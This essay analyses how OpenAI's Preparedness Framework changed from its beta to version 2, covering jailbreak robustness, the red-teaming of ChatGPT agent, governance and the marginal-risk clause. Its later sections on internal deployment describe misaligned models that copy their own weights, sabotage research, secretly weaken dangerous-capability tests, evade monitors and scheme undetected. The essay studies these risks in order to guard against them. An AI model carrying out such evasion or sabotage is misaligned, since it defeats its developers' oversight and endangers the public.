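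**Usage monitoring** is for cases in which the model does help a malicious user. Other AI models scan requests and answers for signs of misuse, block some automatically and pass others to human reviewers. OpenAI can ban the user or contact the police. The claim is that monitoring will catch malicious users before they cause an "unacceptable scale of harm". Relevant evidence includes the share of harmful requests that the monitors detect, how quickly reviewers act, how long OpenAI takes to fix a known jailbreak, and how many accounts a tester can open without being noticed.

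**Trust-based access** is the claim that the people who get the model will not misuse it in a way that could cause severe harm. OpenAI may verify customers' identities, limit the strongest abilities to users it trusts, and widen access gradually. The appendix suggests less evidence for this claim than for any other. Its only suggested check is to watch for abuse as the group of users grows, which would reveal dishonest customers only after they had received the model.

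A safeguard that works for one kind of harm may not work for another. Someone running a long series of cyberattacks may need thousands of answers from the model, which gives monitors many chances to notice. But a person stuck on one step in making a pathogen may need only a few answers, and would still have the information after being banned.

Stein-Perlman raised a related objection to one of OpenAI's proposed measures of robustness, the number of jailbreaks seen in past deployments. A low number may show that ordinary users seldom succeed, but not that a sophisticated team would fail after spending weeks on a new model. He suggested that OpenAI might be thinking of harms that become serious only when many groups misuse the model, for which the number would be more useful.

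The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who had also reviewed the beta, objected more broadly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025) that OpenAI considers only plausible routes to harm that it can list in advance. He accepted that this can work for models that do only what humans could anticipate, but said it cannot work for systems smarter than the people making the list. His objection matters less for misuse by human attackers, whose methods experts can study, although OpenAI may still overlook a new method.

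### Why rerunning the tests can mislead

OpenAI called the beta's practice of rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed", but did not explain why in the change log. Stein-Perlman gives a likely reason in a footnote to his critique. Safeguards usually work when someone asks a dangerous question directly, so the safeguarded model does badly on the test. But that result is little evidence that the safeguards would stop a user who knows how to jailbreak the model.

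A model that refuses 97% of dangerous requests would score close to zero on a rerun of the capability tests and easily pass. But if each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, someone who tries 100 different wordings has about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. The low score, though accurate for a single attempt, would greatly understate the chance that a persistent user succeeds.

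OpenAI's work on gpt-oss supports this argument. The released model scored near zero on some biology questions only because it refused to answer, so a rerun on that model would have measured how often it refused rather than what an attacker could get from it. This case is extreme because attackers can retrain an open model, but a jailbreak can also draw out answers that a model on OpenAI's servers would otherwise refuse to give.

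The argument is weaker against the beta as OpenAI wrote it. The company had promised to look for the "worst known case" when it tested the mitigated model, and to use the best known techniques for drawing out the model's abilities when it filled in the Scorecard. Evaluators who took this seriously would have tried to jailbreak the model before scoring it, so they could have discovered that its refusals were fragile. Part of the flaw was that OpenAI could easily satisfy the rule with a weak test.

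Even a rigorous rerun would have missed the effects of banning users or verifying their identities, because those measures are not part of the model. Version 2 handles them better, but checking each safeguard separately can make a system look safer than it is. The model and the monitor may each do well in their own tests even if the same strange wording gets past both.

OpenAI could combine the two approaches by assessing each safeguard separately, then having skilled attackers use the finished product to attempt the tasks in the original capability tests. Version 2 comes close to this in its suggestions for expert red-teaming, but it does not require testing the complete system on the same tasks.

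### One biological model under both rules

A new model might be able to help someone who has taken one introductory biology course create a known biological threat. Without safety measures, such a model would be "high" under the beta and High under version 2, so OpenAI would have to strengthen its security against theft under both versions.

Under the beta, OpenAI might train this model to refuse dangerous requests and then repeat its tests. The sample Scorecard describes a suitable test, in which undergraduates with some biology coursework try to write instructions for developing a biological agent. Some use only a search engine, while others also use the model. If the model still gives beginners meaningful help, its score remains "high" and OpenAI cannot release it. If it now helps only existing experts, its score falls to "medium" and OpenAI can release it.

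Under version 2, the model remains High even if it refuses every question in the test. OpenAI would need to consider how a determined beginner might get around the refusals, perhaps with a jailbreak or by splitting a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts and sending them from several accounts. It might train the model to resist jailbreaks and use monitoring to link the accounts. Staff would decide how well these measures have to work, test them and report the results to the SAG.

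Good refusals might be enough for release under both the beta and version 2. The two could give different results for a special version of the model that answers all of vaccine researchers' questions. It would still score "high" in a rerun of the beta's tests, so OpenAI would have to rely on the note about trusted parties to release it. Version 2 covers this case directly through trust-based access, and OpenAI would have to explain why it trusts the researchers.

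### How the condition changed in each category

The beta applied the same rule to all four categories. Version 2 sets different conditions for the areas that those categories covered.

| Area | Condition for release in version 2 |
|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | At High: safeguards against misuse and security controls |
| Cybersecurity | At High: safeguards against misuse and security controls |
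| AI self-improvement | At High: security controls; **unclear** whether other safeguards are also necessary |
| Persuasion | None in the framework |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | No threshold; possible extra safeguards in consultation with the US government |
| Long-range autonomy and self-replication | No threshold of their own |

OpenAI chose the three Tracked Categories with five criteria. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible path to harm, and that harm must be severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Net new" means that people could not cause the harm in the same way or at the same scale with the tools of 2021. Measurement is the obstacle to tracking nuclear weapons abilities, because much of the necessary expertise is classified. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about nuclear weapons.

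#### Persuasion

The treatment of persuasion changed the most. Under the beta, OpenAI could not release a model that could sway a whole country until it had reduced the risk. Version 2 does not even require OpenAI to measure this ability. The company now relies on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigations of misuse. It wrote that persuasion does not meet its criteria, without specifying which ones, and that many of the problems need solutions across society.

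The only technical reason Mowshowitz could find for leaving persuasion out was the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable. He argued that this gets the danger wrong, because people a model has persuaded may not want to undo the effects. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn for their Fortune article, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), thought it reasonable to deal with persuasion through terms of service. He noted that the risk is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than help with a biological attack. The removal also seemed right to Stein-Perlman, though he remained somewhat worried about manipulation and deception.

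The objection about measurement has some merit, because a laboratory study can show that a conversation changes people's opinions but not that a model would swing an election. Still, the timing looks bad. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" in this category, one level below the line that would have blocked their release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune that it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks less priority just as their systems approached them.

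The beta's persuasion category also included tests for deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information. Version 2 still mentions deception under a Research Category on undermining safeguards, and social engineering under long-range autonomy. OpenAI studies both, but neither has a threshold that can block a release.

#### AI self-improvement

Version 2 is inconsistent about self-improvement. Its general rule requires any model with High capability to have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk before deployment. But its table of requirements for each category lists only security controls for High self-improvement. Those controls could prevent theft of the model, but they would not limit what customers do with it.

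The two passages would be consistent if High self-improvement did not yet pose a direct risk of severe harm through customers, because deployment safeguards would then have little risk to minimize. OpenAI describes this threshold as a sign that AI research may be starting to accelerate, and as a point by which it should have made progress on safety research and security. But version 2 defines every High threshold as a capability level that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm.

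Mowshowitz read the table literally and concluded that OpenAI would accept offering such a model to the public through its API. He added that OpenAI might still keep the most capable versions private for commercial reasons, since no company would want its competitors to have anything close to a superhuman AI researcher. Under the beta, a model that could do open-ended research tasks on OpenAI's own training code would have been "high" in autonomy, and OpenAI would have had to reduce that risk to "medium" before release.

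The inconsistency had not affected a release by July 2026. In the *o3 and o4-mini system card*, which covers the first launch under version 2, the SAG found that neither model reached High in any category. More than a year later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classed all three models as High in biology and cybersecurity but not in self-improvement. If a later model reaches High in self-improvement, OpenAI will have to decide which of the two passages to follow.

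### ChatGPT agent, the first High release in biology

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it combines multi-step research with a browser, a terminal for running code, and access to outside services such as Google Drive.

OpenAI treated this release as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It called this a precaution and activated the safeguards that go with High capability. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that OpenAI had never treated a launch this way, and that the agent did appear riskier than earlier models on certain safety tests.

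OpenAI trained the model not to give dangerous answers and added a monitor to stop those that got through. It also planned to fix weaknesses quickly when it learned of them and to ban offending users. Of version 2's three claims, these protections relied mainly on robustness and usage monitoring.

Stein-Perlman summarized the results in *ChatGPT Agent* (2025). The model's training prevented bad outputs for 88% of inputs on one test set and 97% on another. The monitor scored 84% on a different set. He judged both layers moderately robust but warned that sophisticated users might do much better than the tests suggest.

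If the two layers failed independently, and the monitor did equally well on the other test sets, roughly 2% of dangerous requests would get past both on the test set where the model did worse (12% × 16%) and roughly 0.5% on the other (3% × 16%). Both assumptions are probably too optimistic, because wordings that confuse the model may also confuse the monitor. But OpenAI has more chances to notice and ban someone who needs dozens of attempts. The most serious threat is a jailbreak that reliably defeats both layers, which an average over test questions would hardly reveal.

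Stein-Perlman reported that outside red-teamers, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and the research organization FAR.AI, found such vulnerabilities, which OpenAI then fixed. The fixes made the product safer but left it unclear how hard it would be to find more vulnerabilities. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a database hosted by MIT, adds that SecureBio did biological evaluations and red-teaming, and that OpenAI has a program that rewards people who find biological safety flaws.

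UK AISI had unusually deep access for an outside tester. It began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, two months before the launch, and continued with GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and access to the internal monitors' reasoning. OpenAI also disabled some safeguards so that testers could examine others more directly. This testing is close to what version 2 recommends, and is much more informative than repeating a capability test on the finished model.

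In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called OpenAI's approach to the release "industry-leading". It commended the company for choosing the High classification without waiting for definitive evidence, and for its extensive outside testing and continuing monitoring. NTI still thought that whether the approach could prevent misuse while allowing beneficial work depended on questions that remained open.

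OpenAI was less transparent about other parts of its case. Version 2 requires security controls as well as misuse safeguards for a model with High biological capability. In *ChatGPT Agent*, Stein-Perlman noted that OpenAI did not say whether it had put the required security controls in place. He thought that even a clear statement that it had would have meant little, because the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove the claim. The published percentages show how well the safeguards did on particular tests, but not why those results were enough to release the product.

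Treating the agent as High let OpenAI concentrate on safeguards instead of arguing at length about whether the model had reached the threshold. A model is easier to safeguard on the company's own servers than when its weights are open. A High classification could have prevented the release of gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released the following month.

The precaution soon became common. OpenAI gave the same classification to GPT-5's reasoning model, again without definitive evidence that it could help a novice in this way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the first general-purpose model with mitigations for High capability in cybersecurity. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating even Luna, the cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family, as High in both areas.

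### Whether version 2 is weaker

In both versions, OpenAI may release a model that would be dangerous without safeguards if it judges the safeguards good enough. News coverage of version 2 overstated the change to the release rule. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the dangers, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". But the old limit applied to the risk remaining after mitigation, while High in version 2 describes a model's abilities before safeguards.

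Mowshowitz recognized this, although he also called the new rule "a rather large retreat on the commitments". He wrote that it was "not a functional change", since both versions rely on safeguards to deal with High risk. The change was in how clearly OpenAI described its plan. The beta did not specify how the company would bring a score down, so readers could hope that it would remove dangerous abilities from its models. Version 2 makes clear that OpenAI expects to rely on measures such as refusals, monitoring and limits on access. Mowshowitz doubted that these could hold for long if a model was well above the High threshold, and he considered the new version a step backwards overall.

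Stein-Perlman viewed the method more favourably. He called the beta's approach to misuse "deeply confused" and thought claims such as robustness were a valid way to show that a release is safe. His main complaint was that version 2 does not specify how strong the evidence for those claims must be.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make a more sweeping criticism in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They analysed version 2 with affordance theory, which studies what an object allows or encourages people to do. They asked whether each important clause demands, requests, encourages or merely allows an action. They concluded that version 2 requests the evaluation of a few risks but demands none, encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "medium" capabilities, and allows its chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones.

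The analysis by Coggins and colleagues shows why the public should not treat version 2 as a guarantee. OpenAI's leadership can reject the SAG's advice, and the policy has no legal force of its own. But most of this was equally true of the beta, which also allowed the leadership to act without the SAG. By their standard, hardly any voluntary policy would count as requiring anything, so their result does not show that version 2 is weaker than the beta. One of their supporting points was also out of date, since they wrote that the chief executive helps lead the board's safety committee, which he had left in 2024.

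The criticism about "medium" models has the same limitation. Coggins and colleagues inferred that version 2 encourages their release because OpenAI dropped the label. They cited o1, which OpenAI rated "medium" in biology and persuasion, but OpenAI released it under the beta, which openly permitted the release of "medium" models. Neither version requires special safeguards for release at that level. Coggins and colleagues can still argue that this threshold is too high, but OpenAI did not raise it by dropping the label.

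The best defence of version 2 is that, under the beta's second score, OpenAI got credit for a model that did badly on a test even if a skilled user could easily restore the dangerous ability. In his 2023 essay *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz welcomed the beta but warned that it relied on OpenAI honouring its spirit and "not gaming the metrics". A company under pressure to launch could have met the letter of the rule by training a model to refuse questions like those in the tests. Version 2 instead focuses on how an attacker would behave, which improved the testing of ChatGPT agent's safeguards.

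This defence does not extend to persuasion, where OpenAI removed the release condition without replacing it with a better one. It also does not fully answer the concern about accountability. The beta's limit let outsiders ask specifically whether the safeguarded model had scored "medium" or below, and OpenAI promised that independent auditors would check its evaluations and mitigations. Under version 2, outsiders test safeguards if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it and good testers are available.

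How much this matters depends on whether OpenAI kept its old promises. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework. Stein-Perlman claimed that OpenAI had never followed its commitments to test fine-tuned versions or commission audits. He called the new wording on outside review "weaker but more honest".

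## Who decides on a deployment, and when requirements may be lowered

Both versions of the framework leave important questions to judgment, such as whether a risk score is right or whether safeguards are strong enough. In both, OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision within management.

### From evidence to decision

In the beta, the process started with OpenAI's Preparedness team, which ran the tests and kept the Scorecard. The team was to send a monthly report to the SAG, the leadership and the board of directors. If the evidence pointed to a higher risk level, the SAG would assess the case for changing the score. Its chair would then forward the case to the leadership for a decision, with proposed next steps and the reasons for them, and share it with the board.

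Under version 2, the SAG receives a Capabilities Report and, if the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report. The SAG then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, oversees major model releases and can review the decision.

The balance of power stayed the same between the beta and version 2, and the changes mostly affect who receives information and when. The leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair and can decide without the SAG, which according to both documents has no ability to "filibuster". The board can reverse the leadership's decision or order a different course. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) reported the power to reverse decisions when the beta came out.

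| Matter | Beta | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the evidence | The Preparedness team | No team named |
| Regular reports | Monthly, on a schedule that the SAG chair, leadership or board can change | No fixed schedule |
| Choosing the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Information for the board | Documents arrive without the board having to ask | The committee can see how the process works and can require reports |
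| Information for staff | Reports and decisions, with redactions | A summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, on request |

A specialised committee may examine a release more closely than a full board would. But if it has to request reports, it needs to know which ones to ask for. The beta avoided this problem by requiring reports to be sent without a request. Neither version sets a waiting period between the leadership's decision and the launch, so the board could learn of a mistake too late. The board could still order OpenAI to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but not one whose weights are already public.

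In its November 2026 post on managing frontier risk, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, whereas version 2 makes the SAG responsible for reviewing every covered deployment. The post's wording may be weaker only because its scope is wider and includes decisions during training.

### What a refusal would look like

After reviewing the safeguards for a proposed deployment, the SAG has three options in version 2:

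1. It can find that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and recommend deployment.
2. It can ask for more evidence of how well the safeguards work.
3. It can find the safeguards insufficient, and recommend other deployment conditions or better safeguards that would be sufficient.

The list does not include a recommendation against releasing the model in any form, but the SAG could still recommend against the proposed deployment. Suppose OpenAI proposed to publish the weights of a model with High biological capability, and the SAG concluded that attackers could easily remove its refusals. The SAG could recommend that OpenAI keep the weights private and offer the model through a monitored service instead.

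If no known safeguard would make a model safe enough, the SAG could ask for safeguards that nobody has built yet, or keep asking for evidence that nobody can supply. Either request would delay the release indefinitely, because the framework's core rule forbids deployment until the safeguards are sufficient. The SAG therefore doesn't need a separate power to block a deployment, as long as the leadership accepts its findings.

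Still, OpenAI framed the SAG's job as finding a way to release the model. In both versions, OpenAI asks the group to make its recommendations as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible. The beta added that pausing deployment or development would be a last resort, "but potentially necessary". Version 2 omits this remark, which had both discouraged pausing and explicitly acknowledged that a pause might be needed.

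The leadership has broader options, since version 2 makes it responsible for "go/no-go decisions". OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in 2026. It said in the November post that it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. This suggests a delay of the kind the second and third options allow. OpenAI did not say in the post who had made the decision.

### Accepting the remaining risk

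Version 2 makes OpenAI's leadership responsible for "accepting any residual risks", meaning the risk of severe harm that remains with the safeguards in place. Someone has to accept some risk because no safeguard is perfect, and having a named person answer for that decision is useful.

The core rule seems to forbid the leadership from accepting more risk than the SAG considers acceptable, but the SAG only makes recommendations. If the SAG found the safeguards too weak and the chief executive disagreed, OpenAI could release the model unless the board stepped in, so the leadership would in effect be judging its own compliance with the rule.

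The leadership had the same power under the beta, where it also made the final decision on changes to the Scorecard, but using that power would have been more awkward. To release a model that the SAG considered "high" after mitigation, the leadership would have had to approve a score of "medium" despite the SAG's reading of the tests. Under version 2, it can accept every test result and still release the model by concluding that the safeguards are good enough.

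Staff are the most likely to notice such a disagreement. They can request a summary of the SAG's recommendation, compare it with what OpenAI released, and report a suspected violation through the company's policy for raising concerns. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but does not say whether this will include the SAG's recommendation.

### The marginal risk clause

Section 4.3 of version 2 allows OpenAI to require weaker safeguards in response to a competitor. It applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area, but only if it meets three conditions:

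- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The reasoning is about marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds to what already exists. Suppose a competitor offers an unprotected model that can help people make a known biological weapon. Anyone ChatGPT refuses can use that model instead, so OpenAI's refusals prevent very little harm, but they still inconvenience vaccine researchers. If OpenAI relaxed the safeguards on an equally capable model, the researchers would benefit and the danger would hardly grow.

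This argument depends on the two models being close substitutes. If OpenAI's model is more capable, easier to use or better known, some of the hundred would succeed only with its help. OpenAI would have to estimate how many while it was losing customers to a less careful competitor.

The third condition keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it does not stop standards from falling across the industry. If every company adopted the same clause, one reckless release could let all the others weaken their safeguards to just above the level of the worst. The condition on overall risk ought to prevent this, but each company would assess only its own step, and small steps can add up to a large increase in risk. Public acknowledgement is the easiest condition for outsiders to enforce, because they can see whether OpenAI has made an announcement.

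A competitor's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions when OpenAI has not invoked section 4.3. Under version 2, the SAG should consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, including public evidence of how other developers protect their models. The three conditions in section 4.3 do not explicitly cover this ordinary judgment. A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore make the SAG more lenient without OpenAI announcing it, although OpenAI may have intended section 4.3 to govern every such case.

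OpenAI can also lower a requirement by rewriting the framework. The SAG reviews the proposed change and the leadership decides, but the board can reverse that decision. OpenAI removed the release condition for persuasion this way in 2025, without a competitor having to act first. Version 2 dropped the beta's requirement that anyone proposing a change submit the evidence for and against it.

In late 2026, OpenAI proposed another way to deal with competitive pressure, according to *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, an article by the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна. It called on leading developers to adopt common standards and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies would not suffer commercially. If competitors agreed and complied, OpenAI would have much less reason to use section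 4.3.

### Press accounts, and whether OpenAI has used the clause

Version 2 lets OpenAI deploy a Critical model, whatever its rivals do, if it has sufficient safeguards during both development and deployment. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated "Critical", to vetted customers (Channel NewsAsia, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, 2026). The clause about rivals' releases also covers Critical capability, but it applies only if a rival has released a similar model without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn described a looser condition in 2025, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

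The article quotes a one-sentence version of the clause that does not appear in the framework, and it leaves out the three conditions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, responded to the idea by telling Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the line as a sign that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions.

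The conditions address part of Marcus's criticism, because OpenAI could not use the clause merely to catch up with a rival that protects its models equally well. His claim that none of the commitments is "carved in stone" is stronger, because OpenAI would itself judge whether it had met the conditions, and it can amend them.

OpenAI would have to disclose publicly any use of section 4.3. The best-known releases under version 2 do not appear to have used it. OpenAI justified releasing ChatGPT agent by the safeguards it had added, and it announced "stronger safeguards" for Astra. The gpt-oss release came closer to the clause's logic, since OpenAI compared the model with competing open models to estimate how much danger it would add. But the SAG had found that gpt-oss was below High, so OpenAI had no High safeguards to relax.

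### What OpenAI promised to check and publish

The beta does not make clear whether the public would see the Scorecard. OpenAI introduced the Scorecard as a section of the published document where the company would "indicate our current assessments" of risk, but the rule on access to reports and decisions mentions only the board and people within OpenAI.

It was clearer about audits. Qualified third parties would check the Scorecard evaluations and the related mitigations, either by reproducing the results or by reviewing the methods. The SAG would set the schedule, and the leadership or board could ask for an audit at any time. But OpenAI noted in its example scenarios that this assumed "qualified and effective auditors can be found".

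Version 2 no longer commits OpenAI to audits of capability tests and leaves outside testing largely to the company's discretion. The main exception is security, where OpenAI still requires regular third-party audits of the controls that protect models with High capability. The SAG may also seek independent expert opinions.

OpenAI was more specific about publication. For major deployments, it promised to release the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each Tracked Category and its reasoning for the decision. If the model is beyond a High threshold, OpenAI will also describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarize this material to protect safety or intellectual property.

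Much depends on which deployments count as major. The week version 2 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider it a frontier model. Miranda Bogen criticised this practice, telling Goldman and Kahn that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" to avoid publishing evaluations of powerful new models.

In November 2026, OpenAI went further than version 2 requires. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Depending on the assessment, they can examine unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and question the researchers responsible for them. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would detect it.

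In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of a September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. Apollo's team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

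These assessments give outsiders much deeper access than an ordinary pre-launch test. They concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they do not replace the beta's audits, which would have checked the scores that determined whether OpenAI could release a model.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face incident. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this in a statement to Engadget (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026), saying that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Engadget corrected its article and apologised. It understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no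 longer led the team.

The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI did not dispute that senior staff within existing teams had taken responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* relayed the newspaper's account that Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that can repeatedly improve itself.

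The beta gave only the Preparedness team the job of keeping the Scorecard, writing the monthly report and requesting urgent reviews, so OpenAI would have had to amend the document if it closed the team. Version 2 does not mention the team. It makes the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the head of the safety organization jointly responsible for overseeing the framework, and OpenAI could split up the team's work without breaking any of the framework's rules.

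Constantin worried that no single team would now see all the risks together. This matters because dangerous abilities can combine. In version 2, OpenAI warned that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might evade monitoring and so weaken the company's control over every other risk. Jain and the SAG can still look across all the categories, but they depend on the specialists to recognise when a finding in one area matters in another.

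## When use inside OpenAI requires safeguards

Employees are usually the first to use a new model for practical work, and they can give it access that no customer has. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in November that staff can let internally deployed models use the internet, Slack, code repositories and company infrastructure, which raises the risk. OpenAI had written in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

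### How an unreleased model could cause harm

An engineer might ask an AI agent to work overnight on making a program faster. The agent needs permission to read the code, run commands and perhaps log in to other machines. If it deletes the wrong files, or finds and uses a colleague's password, people might not notice until the morning.

The agent in this example is only careless, but OpenAI also has to consider misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on a coding model, gives two examples of what such a model might do inside the company. It could copy its own weights out of OpenAI's systems, or it could sabotage research. Strong hacking skills make both easier, because they help the model get past access restrictions and monitors that would otherwise stop many attempts. Sabotage could eventually harm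 people outside OpenAI too. If a model secretly weakened a test for dangerous abilities, OpenAI might release a successor without knowing it had those abilities.

Safeguards against malicious customers do little to protect against a misaligned agent used inside OpenAI. Refusals work when someone makes a dangerous request, but a misaligned agent may cause harm while working on an innocent one. Identity checks don't help either, because the users are OpenAI's own employees. The company needs ways to limit what the agent can do, monitor it while it works and stop it before it causes harm.

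### What the beta required

The beta's "medium" limit on deployment probably did not apply to employees' use of a model, since OpenAI defined deployment as release for external impact. But other rules could still affect their use.

To meet the security rule for models rated "high" before mitigation, OpenAI might limit access to a short list of people, require strict approval, and run the model only in restricted environments. OpenAI intended these measures to prevent theft, but they would also have limited which employees could use the model and where. They would not have controlled what the model did with any access an approved employee gave it.

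The beta also prohibited further development of a model that was still "critical" after mitigation. This limit did not directly forbid staff from using a finished model. It could still have made staff use safer, because OpenAI promised to have sufficient mitigations in place by the time a model reached "critical" risk. If OpenAI kept this promise, the mitigations would already exist when employees started using the model.

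Only one sentence in the beta set an alignment requirement. To protect against "critical" risk, OpenAI needed "dependable evidence" that a model would not start tasks at that risk level unless someone explicitly told it to. This requirement applied whether or not the model was released, so it covered use inside the company. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman called the sentence "extremely frustrating" because OpenAI did not explain how it would tell whether a model met the condition, or how certain it had to be. He thought a model that truly met the condition would be close to safe, but that meeting it would probably be difficult and that OpenAI was clearly not taking it seriously.

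The beta therefore required OpenAI to protect a model with "high" cyber risk against theft, but not to check, before employees used it, that the model would not attack the company's own systems.

The beta was stricter about models that could escape. It rated a model "critical" for autonomy if the model could copy itself out of OpenAI under the security in place at the time. The sample Scorecard includes a test of this ability, in which the model tries to break through the defences around its own weights. OpenAI could not have continued to develop such a model until it had reduced the risk. In version 2, the closest equivalent is a Research Category, autonomous replication and adaptation, which has no threshold that would stop development or use.

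### Which capabilities trigger misalignment safeguards in version 2

Version 2 closes much of the gap at "high", but it does so explicitly only for cybersecurity. When a model reaches High cyber capability, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", as well as security controls and misuse safeguards. It also promises to contribute to better policies and tools for cyberdefence.

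For High capability in biology and chemistry, version 2 lists no safeguards specifically for internal deployment. The difference from cybersecurity is understandable. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen still needs people or equipment to do the laboratory work, so malicious users are the more immediate danger. An agent that is good at hacking already has the computer it needs.

It is harder to see why High self-improvement requires only security controls. A model reaches this threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable assistant with the skills of a mid-career research engineer. OpenAI's researchers would almost certainly have to use it widely for it to have this effect. Such a model would probably write and change the code that trains and tests later models, giving it more opportunities for sabotage than almost any other model. Security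 controls might stop it from copying its weights to an outside server, but they would be less effective against flaws it introduced into code it was allowed to edit. Stein-Perlman tentatively wished that internal deployment of these models also triggered misalignment safeguards.

This omission may not matter much in practice. A model that can do a research engineer's work will probably also be good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so it may trigger the safeguards by reaching the cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI's models reached High in cybersecurity first.

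The appendix to version 2 seems broader than the table of requirements. OpenAI wrote there that "several" of the Tracked Categories pose risks when models can cause severe harm by themselves. As Stein-Perlman pointed out, this suggests OpenAI might use misalignment safeguards for other capabilities too, but the company did not specify which ones.

The requirement also covers only "large-scale" use, so a trial with twenty engineers would probably fall outside it. Wider use makes an accident more likely but not necessarily more severe, and a single agent with the right credentials could do serious damage even in a small trial.

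### Five ways to justify internal use

OpenAI has to justify its safeguards against misalignment the same way it justifies those against misuse, but it can choose from five claims instead of three. These claims also cover a model that an attacker has taken over, for example with instructions hidden on a web page.

| Claim | What OpenAI would have to show | Suggested evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself | Tests of long-range autonomy |
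| Value alignment | The model avoids causing harm in unfamiliar situations, even without instructions | Experts' attempts to provoke harmful or deceptive behaviour; records of past deployments |
| Instruction alignment | The model understands and follows instructions that rule out severe harm | Large-scale use or realistic tests |
| System oversight | People and other AI models detect harmful actions and prevent them | Tests of whether monitors catch an agent that misbehaves on purpose |
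| System architecture | The model lacks the access it would need to cause harm | Attempts to get past the sandbox and other restrictions |

Good oversight and restrictions on access can protect the company even if the model is misaligned. The claims about values and instructions depend on how the model behaves, and Stein-Perlman was "very concerned" about both claims. He argued that testing a model's behaviour cannot provide strong evidence that it isn't scheming (hiding its real aims from its developers). A scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none would occur during testing.

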